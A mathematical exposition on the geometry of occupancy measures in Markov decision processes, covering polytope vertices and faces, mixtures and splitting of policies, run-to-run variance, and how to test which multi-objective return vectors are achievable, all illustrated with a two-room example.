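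Duplicates have equal expected returns for every reward, but only for the given starting distribution. If the agent instead starts in room 2 with probability 1/10, "always stay" has (x₃, x₄) = (1/10, 0), while "stay in room 1, move in room 2" has (0, 1/20). Corner A splits into these two points, joined by a short edge, and the triangle becomes a quadrilateral. The other two corners are (11/20, 0) for "move in room 1, stay in room 2" and (0, 11/30) for "always move".

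With |A| actions in every state, there are |A|^|S| deterministic stationary policies, so X has at most that many vertices. It has exactly that many if every deterministic policy visits every state. A polytope of dimension D has at least D + 1 vertices. If the agent can reach all states, X has dimension |S|(|A|−1) and therefore at least |S|(|A|−1) + 1 vertices. For the two rooms, the lower and upper bounds are 3 and 4. For ten states with three actions each, they are 21 and 59,049.

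### Faces as processes with fewer actions

A vertex uses one action per visited state, as if all the other actions had been removed from the process. Similarly, every face of X is the set of occupancy measures of the process with some actions removed, where each state keeps at least one.

To see that removing actions gives a face, assign a reward of −1 to every removed action and 0 to every other action. A policy that never uses a removed action has an expected return of 0, and every other policy has a negative return. The occupancy measures that maximize expected return are therefore exactly those achievable without the removed actions.

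Conversely, let F be the face of X on which some reward is largest. The average of the vertices of F is a point x* in F that is positive wherever any point of F is positive. Now let y be any point in X that is zero wherever x* is zero, and extend the segment from y to x* slightly beyond x*, to x* + ε(x* − y). This point satisfies the flow equations, and its entries are non-negative for small ε > 0, so it lies in X. If y had a smaller reward than x*, the extended point would have a larger reward than x*, which is impossible because x* maximizes the reward over X. So y is also in F, and F consists of all points in X that use only the state-action pairs that x* uses. In states that x* never visits, we can keep all the actions, because none of the remaining actions in the visited states leads there.

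In the triangle, removing *move* from room 2 gives the edge AB, removing *stay* from room 2 gives AC, and removing *stay* from room 1 gives BC. Removing *move* from room 1 gives only the vertex A, because the agent then never leaves that room.

For a given reward, the dynamic programming bounds identify which actions to remove. When the reward is time in room 2, only the inequalities for *stay* in room 1 and *move* in room 2 are strict among the four behind the earlier bound of 1/2. Adding up the slack shows that a policy falls short of 1/2 by exactly (x₁ + x₄)/2. Only policies that avoid both actions reach the maximum, so the optimal face is the single point B.

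By the same description, the relative interior of X consists of exactly the points that give positive time to every action in every reachable state. A point that gives zero time to one of these actions lies on the face without that action. This face is proper because the uniformly random policy gives the action positive time. Any stationary policy for a point in the relative interior must therefore randomize in every reachable state with more than one action.

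### Edges and changes in one state

The dimension formula also applies to the reduced process, so a face has dimension Σ(number of remaining actions − 1), summed over the states the agent can still reach. On an edge this sum is 1, so exactly one reachable state has two remaining actions and all the others have one. The endpoints come from two deterministic policies that differ only in that state, and every point between them comes from a stationary policy that randomizes only there. "Move twice, then stay forever" lies on AC because its stationary counterpart randomizes in room 1 and always moves in room 2.

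Similarly, a face of dimension 2 has either one reachable state with three remaining actions or two reachable states with two each. The face is a triangle in the first case and a quadrilateral in the second, unless duplicates reduce the quadrilateral to a triangle, as in the two rooms.

Conversely, take two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. They behave identically until the agent first reaches that state, so either both reach it or neither does. If both do, an edge joins their occupancy measures, and if neither does, their occupancy measures are the same. Mifrani and Noll prove the finite-horizon version and use it to search for vertices, moving from one vertex to its neighbours by changing one action at a time. Because some policies share an occupancy measure, a step may change the policy without changing the point, so the method includes a rule to prevent cycling.

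Because different policies can have the same occupancy measure, two policies at opposite ends of an edge may also differ in more than one state. "Always stay" and "always move" differ in both rooms, yet their occupancy measures, A and C, are joined by an edge. The other policy at A, "stay in room 1, move in room 2", differs from "always move" only in room 1.

If every policy visits every state, different stationary policies give different points of X, and X has the same pattern of vertices, edges and higher faces as the set of stationary policies. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) calls the two polytopes combinatorially equivalent. With two rooms, a stationary policy is a pair of moving probabilities (p, q), so the policies form a square. X is a quadrilateral if the agent may start in either room. If the agent always starts in room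 1, the side of the square with p = 0 shrinks to the point A, and X is a triangle.

Luo and Pappas prove that, under the unichain condition, the vertices for long-run averages are again those of deterministic policies, and the policies at adjacent vertices differ in one state. They also prove that a vertex on the Pareto front has at most |S|(|A|−1) neighbours that are also on the front. The Pareto front is the set of returns at which no policy can improve one metric without making another worse.

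This bound can fail where there are duplicates. Suppose *move* in room 1 leads to room 2 or room 3 with equal probability, and both actions in those rooms lead back to room 1. This house is unichain. Four of its eight deterministic policies stay in room 1 and share one vertex, and the other four have a vertex each. The polytope is a three-dimensional pyramid with a quadrilateral base and the shared vertex as its apex. If the metrics are the six entries of x, every point is on the Pareto front, because the entries always sum to 1 and one can rise only if another falls. The apex then has four neighbours on the front, although the bound is 3. The bound holds for a vertex without duplicates, since each neighbour comes from changing one action in one state.

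All of this describes X without added constraints. Constraints on expected returns can create vertices at which the agent has to randomize. Also, an edge of X does not always map to an edge of the return set V.

### Extreme points in models with an absorbing state

Many problems have no discount factor but end when the agent reaches an absorbing state, which it can't leave and where nothing further counts. The occupancy measure is then the expected number of visits to each state-action pair before the end. Discounting is the special case in which each step is the last with probability 1−γ, so the expected number of visits to each pair is 1/(1−γ) times its discounted share.

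Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, proved the vertex theorem for such models with a fixed starting state. The state and action spaces can be any Borel spaces, including infinite ones such as the real line. The set of occupancy measures may then have no flat faces or corners, so the theorem concerns extreme points. A finite occupancy measure is extreme among the finite ones exactly when it comes from a deterministic stationary policy. The theorem requires no continuity or compactness, and it allows policies that may never reach the absorbing state and have infinite occupancy measures.

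When such policies exist, the extreme points no longer generate the whole set. Piunovskiy and Zhang adapt an example with three states, 0, 1 and 2. The agent starts in state 0, where its action doesn't matter, and goes to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. In state 1 it either waits or goes on to state 2. In state 2 it either waits or tries to leave, which succeeds half the time. Under a deterministic stationary policy, an agent that waits once in state 1 or 2 waits there forever. So if such a policy has a finite occupancy measure, the agent never waits, and it spends an average of 5/2 steps in states 1 and 2 (3 if it goes through state 1 and 2 if it doesn't). If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at each step in state 1 to decide whether to wait, it spends an average of 3 steps in the two states, which no mixture of policies that all average 5/2 can produce. This can't happen in a polytope,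 because a polytope is bounded. The set here is unbounded, since raising the probability of waiting in state 1 towards 1 makes the average time there arbitrarily long but still finite.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, assume instead that the expected time to absorption is finite under every policy. The extreme points of the whole set of occupancy measures are then exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies, and the state space need only be a measurable space. Counting equations does not work with infinitely many states, so they take a randomized policy and construct two variants that change it at a single step, where the variants' action probabilities average to the original ones. They then show that the two variants have different occupancy measures.

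In the two rooms, changing the uniformly random policy only at step 0 gives two variants. One stays at step 0 with probability 1 and has x = (11/16, 3/16, 1/16, 1/16), and the other moves at step 0 with probability 1 and has x = (1/16, 9/16, 3/16, 3/16). Their average is (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8), the occupancy measure of the original policy, so that measure is not a vertex. Averaging the variants' action probabilities also averages their occupancy measures here because the variants differ at only one step.

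### Faces in absorbing models

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, describe the faces under the same assumption of a finite expected time to absorption. An occupancy measure ν belongs to the smallest face containing an occupancy measure μ exactly when ν ≤ cμ for some c > 1, so that no set of state-action pairs is visited more than c times as often under ν as under μ. The relative interior of this face consists of those ν for which μ ≤ cν also holds for some c. The proof extends the segment from ν through μ, as in the finite case.

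If there are finitely many state-action pairs, a suitable c exists whenever ν is zero wherever μ is zero, which recovers the description by removed actions. With infinitely many states, the condition is stricter. Suppose the agent starts in room i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3, …, takes one of two actions, and then stops. Let μ come from a policy that takes the first action with probability 4⁻ⁱ in room i, and let ν come from always taking the first action. On the first action in room i, ν is 4ⁱ times as large as μ, so no single c works for every room. Therefore ν lies outside the smallest face containing μ, even though the policy behind μ uses both actions in every room.

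The paper's further claim that the smallest face containing a mixture μ of p + 1 deterministic stationary policies has dimension at most p is incorrect as stated. Suppose again that the agent starts in room 2 with probability 1/10, so that X is a quadrilateral. An equal mixture of "always stay" and "always move" uses both actions in both rooms, so it lies inside the quadrilateral. The smallest face containing it is therefore X itself, which has dimension 2, while the claim allows at most dimension 1 for two policies. The proof assumes that the face lies within the convex hull of the mixed policies' occupancy measures, which here is only a diagonal of the quadrilateral. The converse does hold for a polytope, since any point on a face of dimension p is a mixture of at most p + 1 of that face's vertices.

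## How a mixture of policies is carried out

A point on an edge of X is a weighted average of two vertices, each corresponding to a deterministic policy. To reach the point, an agent can pick one of the two policies at random at the start and keep to it, randomize between them at every step, or switch from one to the other at a set time. These procedures can produce very different runs even when they have the same expected return for every reward function.

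### Three ways to reach the same point

Let P be the point 1/3 A + 2/3 B, where A is "always stay" and B is "move in room 1, stay in room 2". P has occupancy measure (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and return (1/3, 1/3).

In an initial mixture, the agent randomly draws one policy at the start, for example A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and has to remember which one it drew. In general, let λⱼ be the probability of drawing policy j, and let xʲ be its occupancy measure. At every step, the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a is the average of the probabilities under the individual policies, weighted by λⱼ, so the mixture's occupancy measure is Σⱼ λⱼxʲ.

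A stationary randomized policy needs no memory but does need a new random draw at every step. Dividing each entry of P by the total time spent in its room gives the policy "stay in room 1 with probability 1/2, and always stay in room 2".

On a schedule, the agent follows A for n steps and then B, so it needs a clock. It arrives in room 2 at step n+1, and the steps from then on have a total weight of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. With n = 1, the occupancy measure is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the midpoint of the edge AB. No such schedule reaches P, where the agent's expected share of time in room 2 is 1/3. At P the agent never moves out of room 2, so its share of time there in any single run is either 0 or a power of 1/2 (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). The agent can reach P by randomizing between two schedules. If it moves at step 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays once and moves at step 1, its expected share of time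 in room 2 is 1/3 · 1/2 + 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/3.

### Converting mixture weights into action probabilities

If the agent copies A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 at every step in room 1, it moves with probability 2/3 at each of those steps, and its share of time in room 2 is 2/5 instead of the mixture's 1/3. B gets extra chances to be chosen because the agent repeats the draw until it moves.

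The correct action probabilities follow from the occupancy measure of the mixture. Suppose the policies differ only in state i, and let mⱼ(i) be the share of time that policy j spends there. The mixture has

x(i,a) = Σⱼ λⱼ mⱼ(i) πⱼ(a|i) and m(i) = Σⱼ λⱼ mⱼ(i).

Dividing the first by the second gives a stationary policy that copies policy j in state i with probability

αⱼ = λⱼ mⱼ(i) / Σₗ λₗ mₗ(i).

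The action weight αⱼ is thus policy j's mixture weight times its occupancy of state i, renormalized so that the weights sum to 1. The policies agree in every other state, so no averaging is needed there. At P, the mixture weights are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The agent spends all its time in room 1 under A and half its time there under B, so the products are 1/3 · 1 and 2/3 · 1/2. These are equal, so the agent stays in room 1 with probability 1/2.

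Suppose an observer knows the mixture weights but not which policy was drawn, and finds the agent in room 1 at the random stopping step that defines the discounted share of time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is following A is then 1/2, because B was twice as likely to be drawn but an agent following B is only half as likely to be in room 1.

The same division works when the policies differ in several states, but each state has its own weights. For an equal mixture of "always stay" and "always move", the weights in room 1 are 3/5 and 2/5. In room 2 they are 0 and 1, because an agent that always stays never gets there. The stationary counterpart therefore moves with probability 2/5 in room 1 and always moves in room 2.

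The mixture weights can be recovered from the action weights by dividing each αⱼ by mⱼ(i) and renormalizing. Luo and Pappas derive both conversions for long-run averages by splitting a run into cycles between visits to state i. Suppose the average cycle takes 2 steps under one policy and 10 under another, and the agent tosses a fair coin on each visit to decide which policy to follow until the next. In the long run, the agent follows each policy for half of the cycles but spends 10/12 of its steps following the second, so the second policy has an action weight of 1/2 and a mixture weight of 5/6.

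### Splitting a randomized policy

Someone who has a randomized policy, for example from a linear program, may want to convert it into a mixture of deterministic policies. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives an efficient procedure for this. An earlier conference paper, *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008), sets out the steps for the finite discounted case.

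Splitting at a single state means replacing the random choice there with a mixture of policies that each take one fixed action in that state and are unchanged elsewhere. The weight of the policy that always takes a in state i is

λ(a) = x(i,a) / mₐ(i),

where x belongs to the original policy and mₐ(i) is the share of time in i under the policy with the fixed action. For P this gives (1/3)/1 = 1/3 for staying and (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 for moving. Denardo and colleagues show that these weights are the only ones that work if the agent visits the state. If it never does, any weights will do.

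Splitting one state after another would remove all the randomness, but the number of policies could double with each state. For a policy that randomizes between two actions in ten states, it could reach 1,024. The procedure for many states avoids this by using up the occupancy measure gradually:

1. Choose any deterministic policy φ that uses only actions with positive occupancy.
2. In each state where several actions remain, divide the remaining occupancy of φ's action by the share of time that φ spends in that state. The smallest of these ratios is φ's weight in the mixture. A larger weight would use more of some action than there is.
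3. Subtract φ's weighted occupancy from what remains. In the state with the smallest ratio, φ's action is now used up, so change φ to another remaining action there and return to step 2.
4. When only one state still has several actions, find the weights with the formula for a single state. The last policy gets whatever is left of the total weight of 1.

Take the uniformly random policy, with x = (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8), and start from "always stay" (A). Under A the agent spends all its time in room 1, so the ratio there is 3/8. Room 2 sets no limit because the agent never visits it. A therefore gets weight 3/8, which accounts for all of x's weight on *stay* in room 1. The next policy, B, moves in room 1 and stays in room 2. Only room 2 still has two actions, and the formula for a single state gives B a weight of (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. "Always move" (C) gets the remaining 3/8. The mixture 3/8 A +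 1/4 B + 3/8 C equals x.

Each policy in this sequence differs from the next in exactly one room. Denardo and colleagues prove that such a sequence always exists if some policies may have zero weight, and give an example where one must. An agent starts in either of two rooms with equal probability, can never leave, and chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. The occupancy measures of the four deterministic policies are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the agent's is at the centre. If the first policy in the sequence takes the first action in both rooms, both ratios are 1/2, so both of its actions run out at once. That policy and the one that takes the second action in both rooms each get half the weight. These two policies differ in both rooms, so the sequence needs a third policy between them, with weight 0. Starting from a different corner can give a mixture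 of the other two policies, so the mixture is not always unique.

The number of policies in the sequence is the number of positive entries of x, minus the number of visited states, plus 1. This is one more than the dimension of the smallest face that contains x, because each action used beyond the first in a visited state adds one dimension.

If an agent maximizes one expected return subject to K constraints on others, the linear program has those K constraints in addition to the flow equations. Some optimal solution then uses at most K more actions than a deterministic policy, and it can be split into a mixture of at most K+1 deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues credit Feinberg and Shwartz with this bound and add that consecutive policies in the mixture need to differ in only one state.

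### How many policies a return vector requires

Reproducing an entire occupancy measure can take up to 21 policies for ten states with three actions each. Achieving a particular return vector takes far fewer. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in k-dimensional space is a convex combination of at most k+1 points of the set. Three deterministic policies are therefore enough for two metrics, however many states there are.

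The proof removes superfluous policies one at a time. Suppose v is a weighted average of the returns v₁, …, vₙ, with positive weights λⱼ and n > k+1. Consider the equations

Σ cⱼ = 0 and Σ cⱼvⱼ = 0.

These are k+1 linear equations in n unknowns, so they have a solution in which the cⱼ are not all zero. Replacing each λⱼ by λⱼ − t·cⱼ leaves the total weight and the average unchanged. As t grows from 0, the weights with positive cⱼ shrink, and when the first of them reaches zero, its policy drops out of the mixture. Repeating this leaves at most k+1 policies. The smaller mixture has the same return as the original, though its occupancy measure may differ.

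If the agent may only mix deterministic stationary policies, matching the uniformly random policy in the two rooms takes as many policies as the bound allows. Its return (1/4, 1/2) lies strictly inside the triangle formed by the returns of A, B and C, so the mixture needs all three. On a proper face of the return set, k policies suffice, because such a face has dimension at most k−1. Luo and Pappas apply this to the Pareto front. They show that if an agent's overall cost rises whenever any single cost rises, then an optimal policy is a mixture of at most k deterministic policies, even if the overall cost is nonlinear.

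Main and Randour extend the theorem from discounted totals to almost any numerical function of an entire run, such as a payoff of 1 if the agent reaches a goal before a deadline and 0 otherwise. If every payoff has a finite expectation under every policy, then any achievable vector of k expected payoffs can be achieved by an initial mixture of at most k+1 deterministic policies, which may depend on the history.

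The theorem is hard to prove because a general randomized policy amounts to a lottery over infinitely many deterministic ones, while the theorem allows only finitely many. Main and Randour first show that, for every policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well lexicographically, meaning that the first payoff is compared first and each later payoff only breaks ties. Suppose some achievable vector v were outside the convex hull of the payoff vectors of deterministic policies. Then there would be linear combinations of the payoffs, ranked by priority, on which v lexicographically beats every point of the hull. But by the first result, some deterministic policy does at least as well as v on these combinations, a contradiction.

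If an expectation can be infinite but is always well defined, mixtures of at most k+1 policies can still approximate every achievable vector to any precision. The theorem doesn't require the set of payoffs to be a polytope, and the set may not be one with two different discount factors.

The commuter facing the train strike needs to mix only two plans, "keep trying for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle", although the general bound for two payoffs is three. Because the plans agree until the train has failed twice, the commuter can draw between them either at the start or after the second failure. With the same weights, every possible journey has the same probability either way. The commuter has to count the attempts, so the choice depends on more than the current location. The method for recovering a stationary policy does not help with the deadline, because meeting it depends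 on the total time taken, which is not part of the state.

Mixing is unnecessary in some processes with infinitely many states. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that if neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives positive probability to a single state, deterministic stationary policies achieve every return vector that any policy can achieve. For example, suppose that each room has a meter that shows a new random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and that the reading is part of the state. An agent that stays in room 1 whenever the reading is below 1/2, and moves otherwise, follows a deterministic rule. It has the same return as an agent that tosses a fair coin, because the environment supplies the randomness.

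### Equal occupancy measures and unequal runs

All the ways to reach P have the same expected return, but they differ in how much the share of time in room 2 varies from run to run. With the initial mixture, the share is either 0 or 1/2. Under the stationary policy, the agent moves at step n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the share is then 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The mean of the squared share is therefore 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7, and the variance is 1/7 − 1/9 = 2/63.

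| Procedure | Metric 1 in a single run | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mixture of A and B | 0 with probability 1/3, 1/2 with probability 2/3 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| Stationary randomized policy | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 2/63 ≈ 0.032 |
| Random choice between moving at step 0 and at step 1 | 1/2 with probability 1/3, 1/4 with probability 2/3 | 1/72 ≈ 0.014 |

The first and last rows show the extremes of variance for this occupancy measure. In any single run, metric 1 is either 0 or one of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For a mean of 1/3, its variance is largest if only the outermost values (0 and 1/2) occur, and smallest if only the nearest values on either side of 1/3 (1/4 and 1/2) occur. Metric 2 has the same variances because at P it equals metric 1 in every run.

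Any of these procedures meets the target (1/3, 1/3) in expectation. Someone who will run the agent only once could reasonably prefer the random choice between schedules, which never leaves the agent in room 1 for the entire run. The linear program cannot represent this preference, because the variance differs between policies with the same x and so isn't a function of x.

Denardo and colleagues distinguish the occupancy measure from the probability distribution over runs. The occupancy measure determines the expected return for every reward, and the distribution determines everything else about the runs. Splitting preserves only the occupancy measure. For example, under the stationary policy for P, the agent stays once and then moves with probability 1/4. No mixture of deterministic stationary policies produces this run, because none of those policies can both stay and move in room 1.

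A mixture of history-dependent plans can reproduce a policy's full distribution over runs. This follows from Kuhn's theorem, a game theory result that Main and Randour apply to decision processes, which states that randomizing at each step and randomizing once at the start can produce the same distributions over runs. For the stationary policy at P, the agent can draw a number n at the start, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, then stay n times, move, and stay in room 2. This mixture contains infinitely many plans. The uniformly random policy tosses a coin at every step forever, so its equivalent mixture ranges over uncountably many plans. The finite mixtures in Main and Randour's theorem therefore match the expected payoffs of such a policy, but not its distribution over runs.

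### The frequencies of one long run

With discounting, the share of time in a single run does not approach a fixed value, because the first few steps keep most of their weight. Long-run averages differ because the weight of those steps shrinks toward zero. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) studies the fraction of the first t steps that an agent spends on each combination of state, action and next state in one run. It compares these frequencies with the polytope of solutions to the average-reward equations, where each x(s,a) is divided among the next states according to P(s′|s,a).

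Their bound applies to every finite process and every policy, including policies that depend on the whole history. The probability that the observed frequencies are at least a distance ε from the polytope after t steps is at most

c₀ · exp(−c₁ε²t),

where the positive constants c₀ and c₁ depend on the process but not on the policy.

The proof uses the fact that a point's distance from a polytope is at most proportional to its largest violation of the defining constraints. Any run satisfies the flow constraints to within 1/t, because the number of times the agent enters a state differs from the number of times it leaves by at most one. The remaining constraints require next states to occur with the right frequencies, which depends on chance. To bound this error for all policies at once, Mannor and Tsitsiklis imagine drawing a long list of next states for each state-action pair in advance.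 The policy affects only how far down each list the agent gets. They then bound the probability of a large error at any point on the lists, so the bound holds even for a policy that reacts to past outcomes.

Transitions in the two-room example are deterministic, so only the error of order 1/t remains. The frequencies need not converge to a single point. For example, if each stay in a room lasts ten times as long as the one before, the frequencies keep oscillating even as they approach the polytope.

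Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove a converse for weakly communicating processes. In such a process, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. For every point of the polytope, there is a policy whose frequencies converge to that point with probability 1. The probability that the frequencies are at least a given distance from the point falls exponentially with time.

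For points in the relative interior, a stationary policy is enough, but on the boundary the agent may need a schedule. Their example is in effect the two rooms without discounting. The target is (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), which means staying in each room half the time. No stationary policy that starts in room 1 can do this. If the policy has a positive chance of moving in each room, the agent spends a positive fraction of its steps moving. Otherwise, it ends up in one room forever. Starting in a random room and always staying gives the right expected frequencies, but any single run stays in one room. The agent can reach the target by spending 1 step in room 1, 2 in room 2, 3 in room 1, and so on. After 100 stretches, it has spent 2,500 steps in room 1 and 2,550 in room 2, and has moved only 99 times.

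In the general construction, the stationary policy recovered at such a point may have several recurrent classes. The schedule visits these classes in rounds, spending time proportional to k in each class during round k. Between classes, the agent follows whichever policy gets it to the next class fastest. After t steps it has made only about √t such trips, so their share of the total time shrinks to zero. On each return to a class, the agent first goes to the state where it last left off. The visits to that class then form one long run of the stationary policy, and the usual convergence results apply.

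Average rewards are linear in these frequencies, so similar bounds hold for reward vectors, even when the rewards are random. If the rewards for each transition are independent draws from a fixed distribution without heavy tails, then under any policy, the probability that a run's average reward vector is at least a given distance from the set of achievable long-run averages falls exponentially with the length of the run. Mannor and Tsitsiklis conclude that, over a long horizon, a policy that changes over time has only an exponentially small chance of doing substantially better than a stationary one.

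## The set of achievable return vectors and how to compute it

A policy with occupancy measure x has expected return Rx, so the set of achievable returns is V = {Rx : x in X}. Like X, V is a polytope, but its space has one dimension per metric, often only two or three, rather than one per state-action pair, of which there may be thousands. One linear program decides whether a given target is in V, but listing all the vertices of V can take far longer.

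### Why V is a polytope

Let x¹, …, xⁿ be the vertices of X. Every point x in X is a weighted average Σλⱼxʲ of them, and because multiplication by R is linear,

Rx = Σ λⱼ Rxʲ.

Every achievable return vector is therefore a convex combination of the returns of deterministic stationary policies. Conversely, an agent can achieve any such combination by drawing policy j at the start with probability λⱼ and following it throughout. V is the convex hull of finitely many points, so it is a polytope.

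Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove this for discounted processes. They assume that the agent may start in any state, but they don't use that assumption in this part of their argument. Luo and Pappas prove the same for long-run averages under the unichain condition, where V does not depend on the starting state. Dima and colleagues prove it for undiscounted processes in which the agent can never return to a state it has left.

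In the two rooms, "always stay" (A) has the return (0, 0), "move in room 1, stay in room 2" (B) has (1/2, 1/2), and "always move" (C) has (1/3, 1). V is the triangle with these corners. To find its inequalities, write v₁ and v₂ for the two metrics and solve the flow equations for the occupancies:

x₄ = (v₂ − v₁)/2, x₃ = (3v₁ − v₂)/2, x₁ = (2 − 3v₁ − v₂)/2.

None of these can be negative, and each condition gives one side of the triangle. (The remaining entry, x₂ = x₃ + 2x₄, is then non-negative as well.)

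| Inequality | Side of V | Action the agent never takes on that side |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ ≤ v₂ | A to B | *move* in room 2 |
| v₂ ≤ 3v₁ | A to C | *stay* in room 2 |
| 3v₁ + v₂ ≤ 2 | B to C | *stay* in room 1 |

### Vertices that disappear

Each face of V is the image of a face of X. The points of V that maximize w·v are the returns of the occupancy measures that maximize expected return for the scalar reward w·r, and those occupancy measures form a face of X. If the face of V is a vertex, every point on the corresponding face of X has that vertex as its return. That face of X has at least one vertex, which is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy, so that policy achieves the vertex of V.

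The converse fails. Suppose the only metric is the time in room 2. R then has a single row, and V is the interval from 0 to 1/2. A and B give its two ends, but "always move" gives 1/3, which is strictly inside. The edges AC and BC of X also do not map to edges of V, because their images are the intervals from 0 to 1/3 and from 1/3 to 1/2, which together fill V. "Always move" is still the unique best policy for some rewards, such as the share of steps with a move, but not for any reward that depends only on the time in room 2.

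### The dimension of V

The dimension of V can be less than k, the number of metrics. If the metrics are the agent's time in room 2 and its time in room 1, they always sum to 1, and V is the segment from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2). In general, the dimension of V is k minus the maximum number of linearly independent vectors w for which w·v is the same for every policy. It also cannot exceed the dimension of X.

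Some relations between metrics are hard to spot in the reward table. Suppose a new metric gives 1 for each move out of room 1 and −1 for each move out of room 2. Its row in R is (0, 1, 0, −1), while the row for time in room 2 is (0, 0, 1, 1). The flow equation for room 2 is x₃ + 2x₄ = x₂. Subtracting x₄ from both sides gives x₃ + x₄ = x₂ − x₄, so the two metrics have the same expected return under every policy.

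All such relations come from the flow equations. If the agent can reach every state, w·v is constant over V exactly when there are numbers y(s), one per state, such that

w·r(s,a) = y(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) y(s′) for every s and a,

with the sum running over the next states s′. Multiplying by x(s,a), adding over all pairs and applying the flow equations gives Σ w·r(s,a)x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ p₀(s)y(s), which does not depend on the policy. In the other direction, a linear function that is constant on X is constant on the whole affine subspace that the flow equations define, because X has the full dimension of that subspace. Such a function must be a combination of the flow equations, and the y(s) are its coefficients. For the difference between the two metrics above, y is 0 in room 1 and −2 in room 2.

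When V is flat, a small rounding error can make an achievable target unachievable. Suppose the metrics are again the time in room 2 and the time in room 1, and someone truncates the target (1/3, 2/3) to two decimals. The result, (0.33, 0.66), sums to 0.99 instead of 1, so no policy can achieve it.

### Testing a single target

To test a target v*, look for an x that satisfies

x ≥ 0, the flow equations, and Rx = v*.

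This is a linear program with |S||A| unknowns and |S| + k equations. Dividing each entry of any solution x by the total time in that entry's state gives a policy that achieves the target. For the target (1/4, 1/2) in the two rooms, the occupancy formulas give x = (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8), so the uniformly random policy achieves it.

For (1/2, 3/4), the same formulas give x₁ = −1/8, so no policy achieves this target. When a target is unachievable, there is always a short proof that anyone can check, which is more convincing than a solver's report of failure. Here, with the weight vector w = (3, 1), the three corners of V score 0, 2 and 2, so no policy scores more than 2, but the target scores 3/2 + 3/4 = 9/4.

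Listing the corners would be impractical in a larger process, but the dynamic programming bounds avoid it. The reward w·r is 0 for staying and 1 for moving in room 1, and 3 for staying and 4 for moving in room 2. Take u = 2 for room 1 and u = 3 for room 2. The bound requires each u(s) to be at least half the immediate reward plus half the u of the next room:

- room 1, *stay*: 2 ≥ 0 + 1
- room 1, *move*: 2 ≥ 1/2 + 3/2
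- room 2, *stay*: 3 ≥ 3/2 + 3/2
- room 2, *move*: 3 ≥ 2 + 1

All four hold, and the agent starts in room 1, so no policy scores above 2. The certificate consists of k weights and one number per state. Checking it takes one inequality per state-action pair and one comparison.

Such a w exists for every target v* outside V. Let v⁰ be the point of V closest to v*, and let w = v* − v⁰. If some v in V scored higher than v⁰, moving slightly from v⁰ towards v would give a point of V closer to v*, which would contradict the choice of v⁰. So v⁰ has the highest score in V, and the target's score exceeds it by the squared distance between v* and v⁰. For the target (1/2, 3/4), the closest point is (0.425, 0.725), so w = (0.075, 0.025), a multiple of (3, 1).

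If the aspiration set is defined by linear inequalities on v, the program applies them to Rx instead and searches for any x that satisfies them.

These programs are small compared with the number of policies, but general-purpose solvers can still be slow on them. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents a method that handles the process and the constraints separately by alternating between two steps. One step solves a planning problem with a penalty for moving far from the current point, and the other projects onto the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the constraints. That set may be curved, as when it contains every occupancy measure within a certain distance of an expert's, or every one above a minimum entropy. In tests on two standard problems, the method quickly found solutions of medium accuracy.

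If no policy satisfies the constraints, the method of Grontas and colleagues detects this and outputs a policy with the smallest violation. The choice of policy depends on how one measures violation. For the target (1/2, 3/4), the closest achievable return is (0.425, 0.725). However, their projection uses the distance between occupancy measures, and the best policy by that standard has a return of about (0.433, 0.702).

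### How many vertices V can have

Every vertex of V is the return vector of a deterministic stationary policy, so V has at most |A|^|S| vertices, and it can have that many. Suppose the agent starts in one of ten rooms with equal probability, can never leave that room, and has two actions. If each room has its own metric, the share of time the agent spends there taking the second action, then V is a ten-dimensional cube. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies gives a different vertex, and each additional room doubles the number.

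With fewer metrics, most of these vertices disappear. Because each room contributes to the return independently, V is a sum of ten segments, one per room. Such a sum has at most 20 vertices in the plane and at most 92 in three dimensions. These limits no longer apply if the agent can travel between rooms, because its choices then affect one another. Li and colleagues counted the vertices on the Pareto front in processes with three metrics, 10 to 50 states and 10 to 20 actions. The number grew roughly in proportion to |S|³|A|. This is far slower than |A|^|S|, but it describes only their test problems and is not a worst-case bound.

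Testing a target does not require listing the vertices, because a single x or a single w is enough to decide whether the target is achievable. With ten states and three actions, there may be 59,049 policies to compare, but the linear program has only 30 unknowns and 10 + k equations. Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, so the test stays feasible even when there are too many vertices to list.

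### One planning problem per direction

Someone who wants to see all the options before choosing a target needs V, or at least its Pareto front. For any weight vector w, solving an ordinary planning problem with reward w·r gives a point on the boundary of V. Repeating this for many weight vectors builds up the shape of V.

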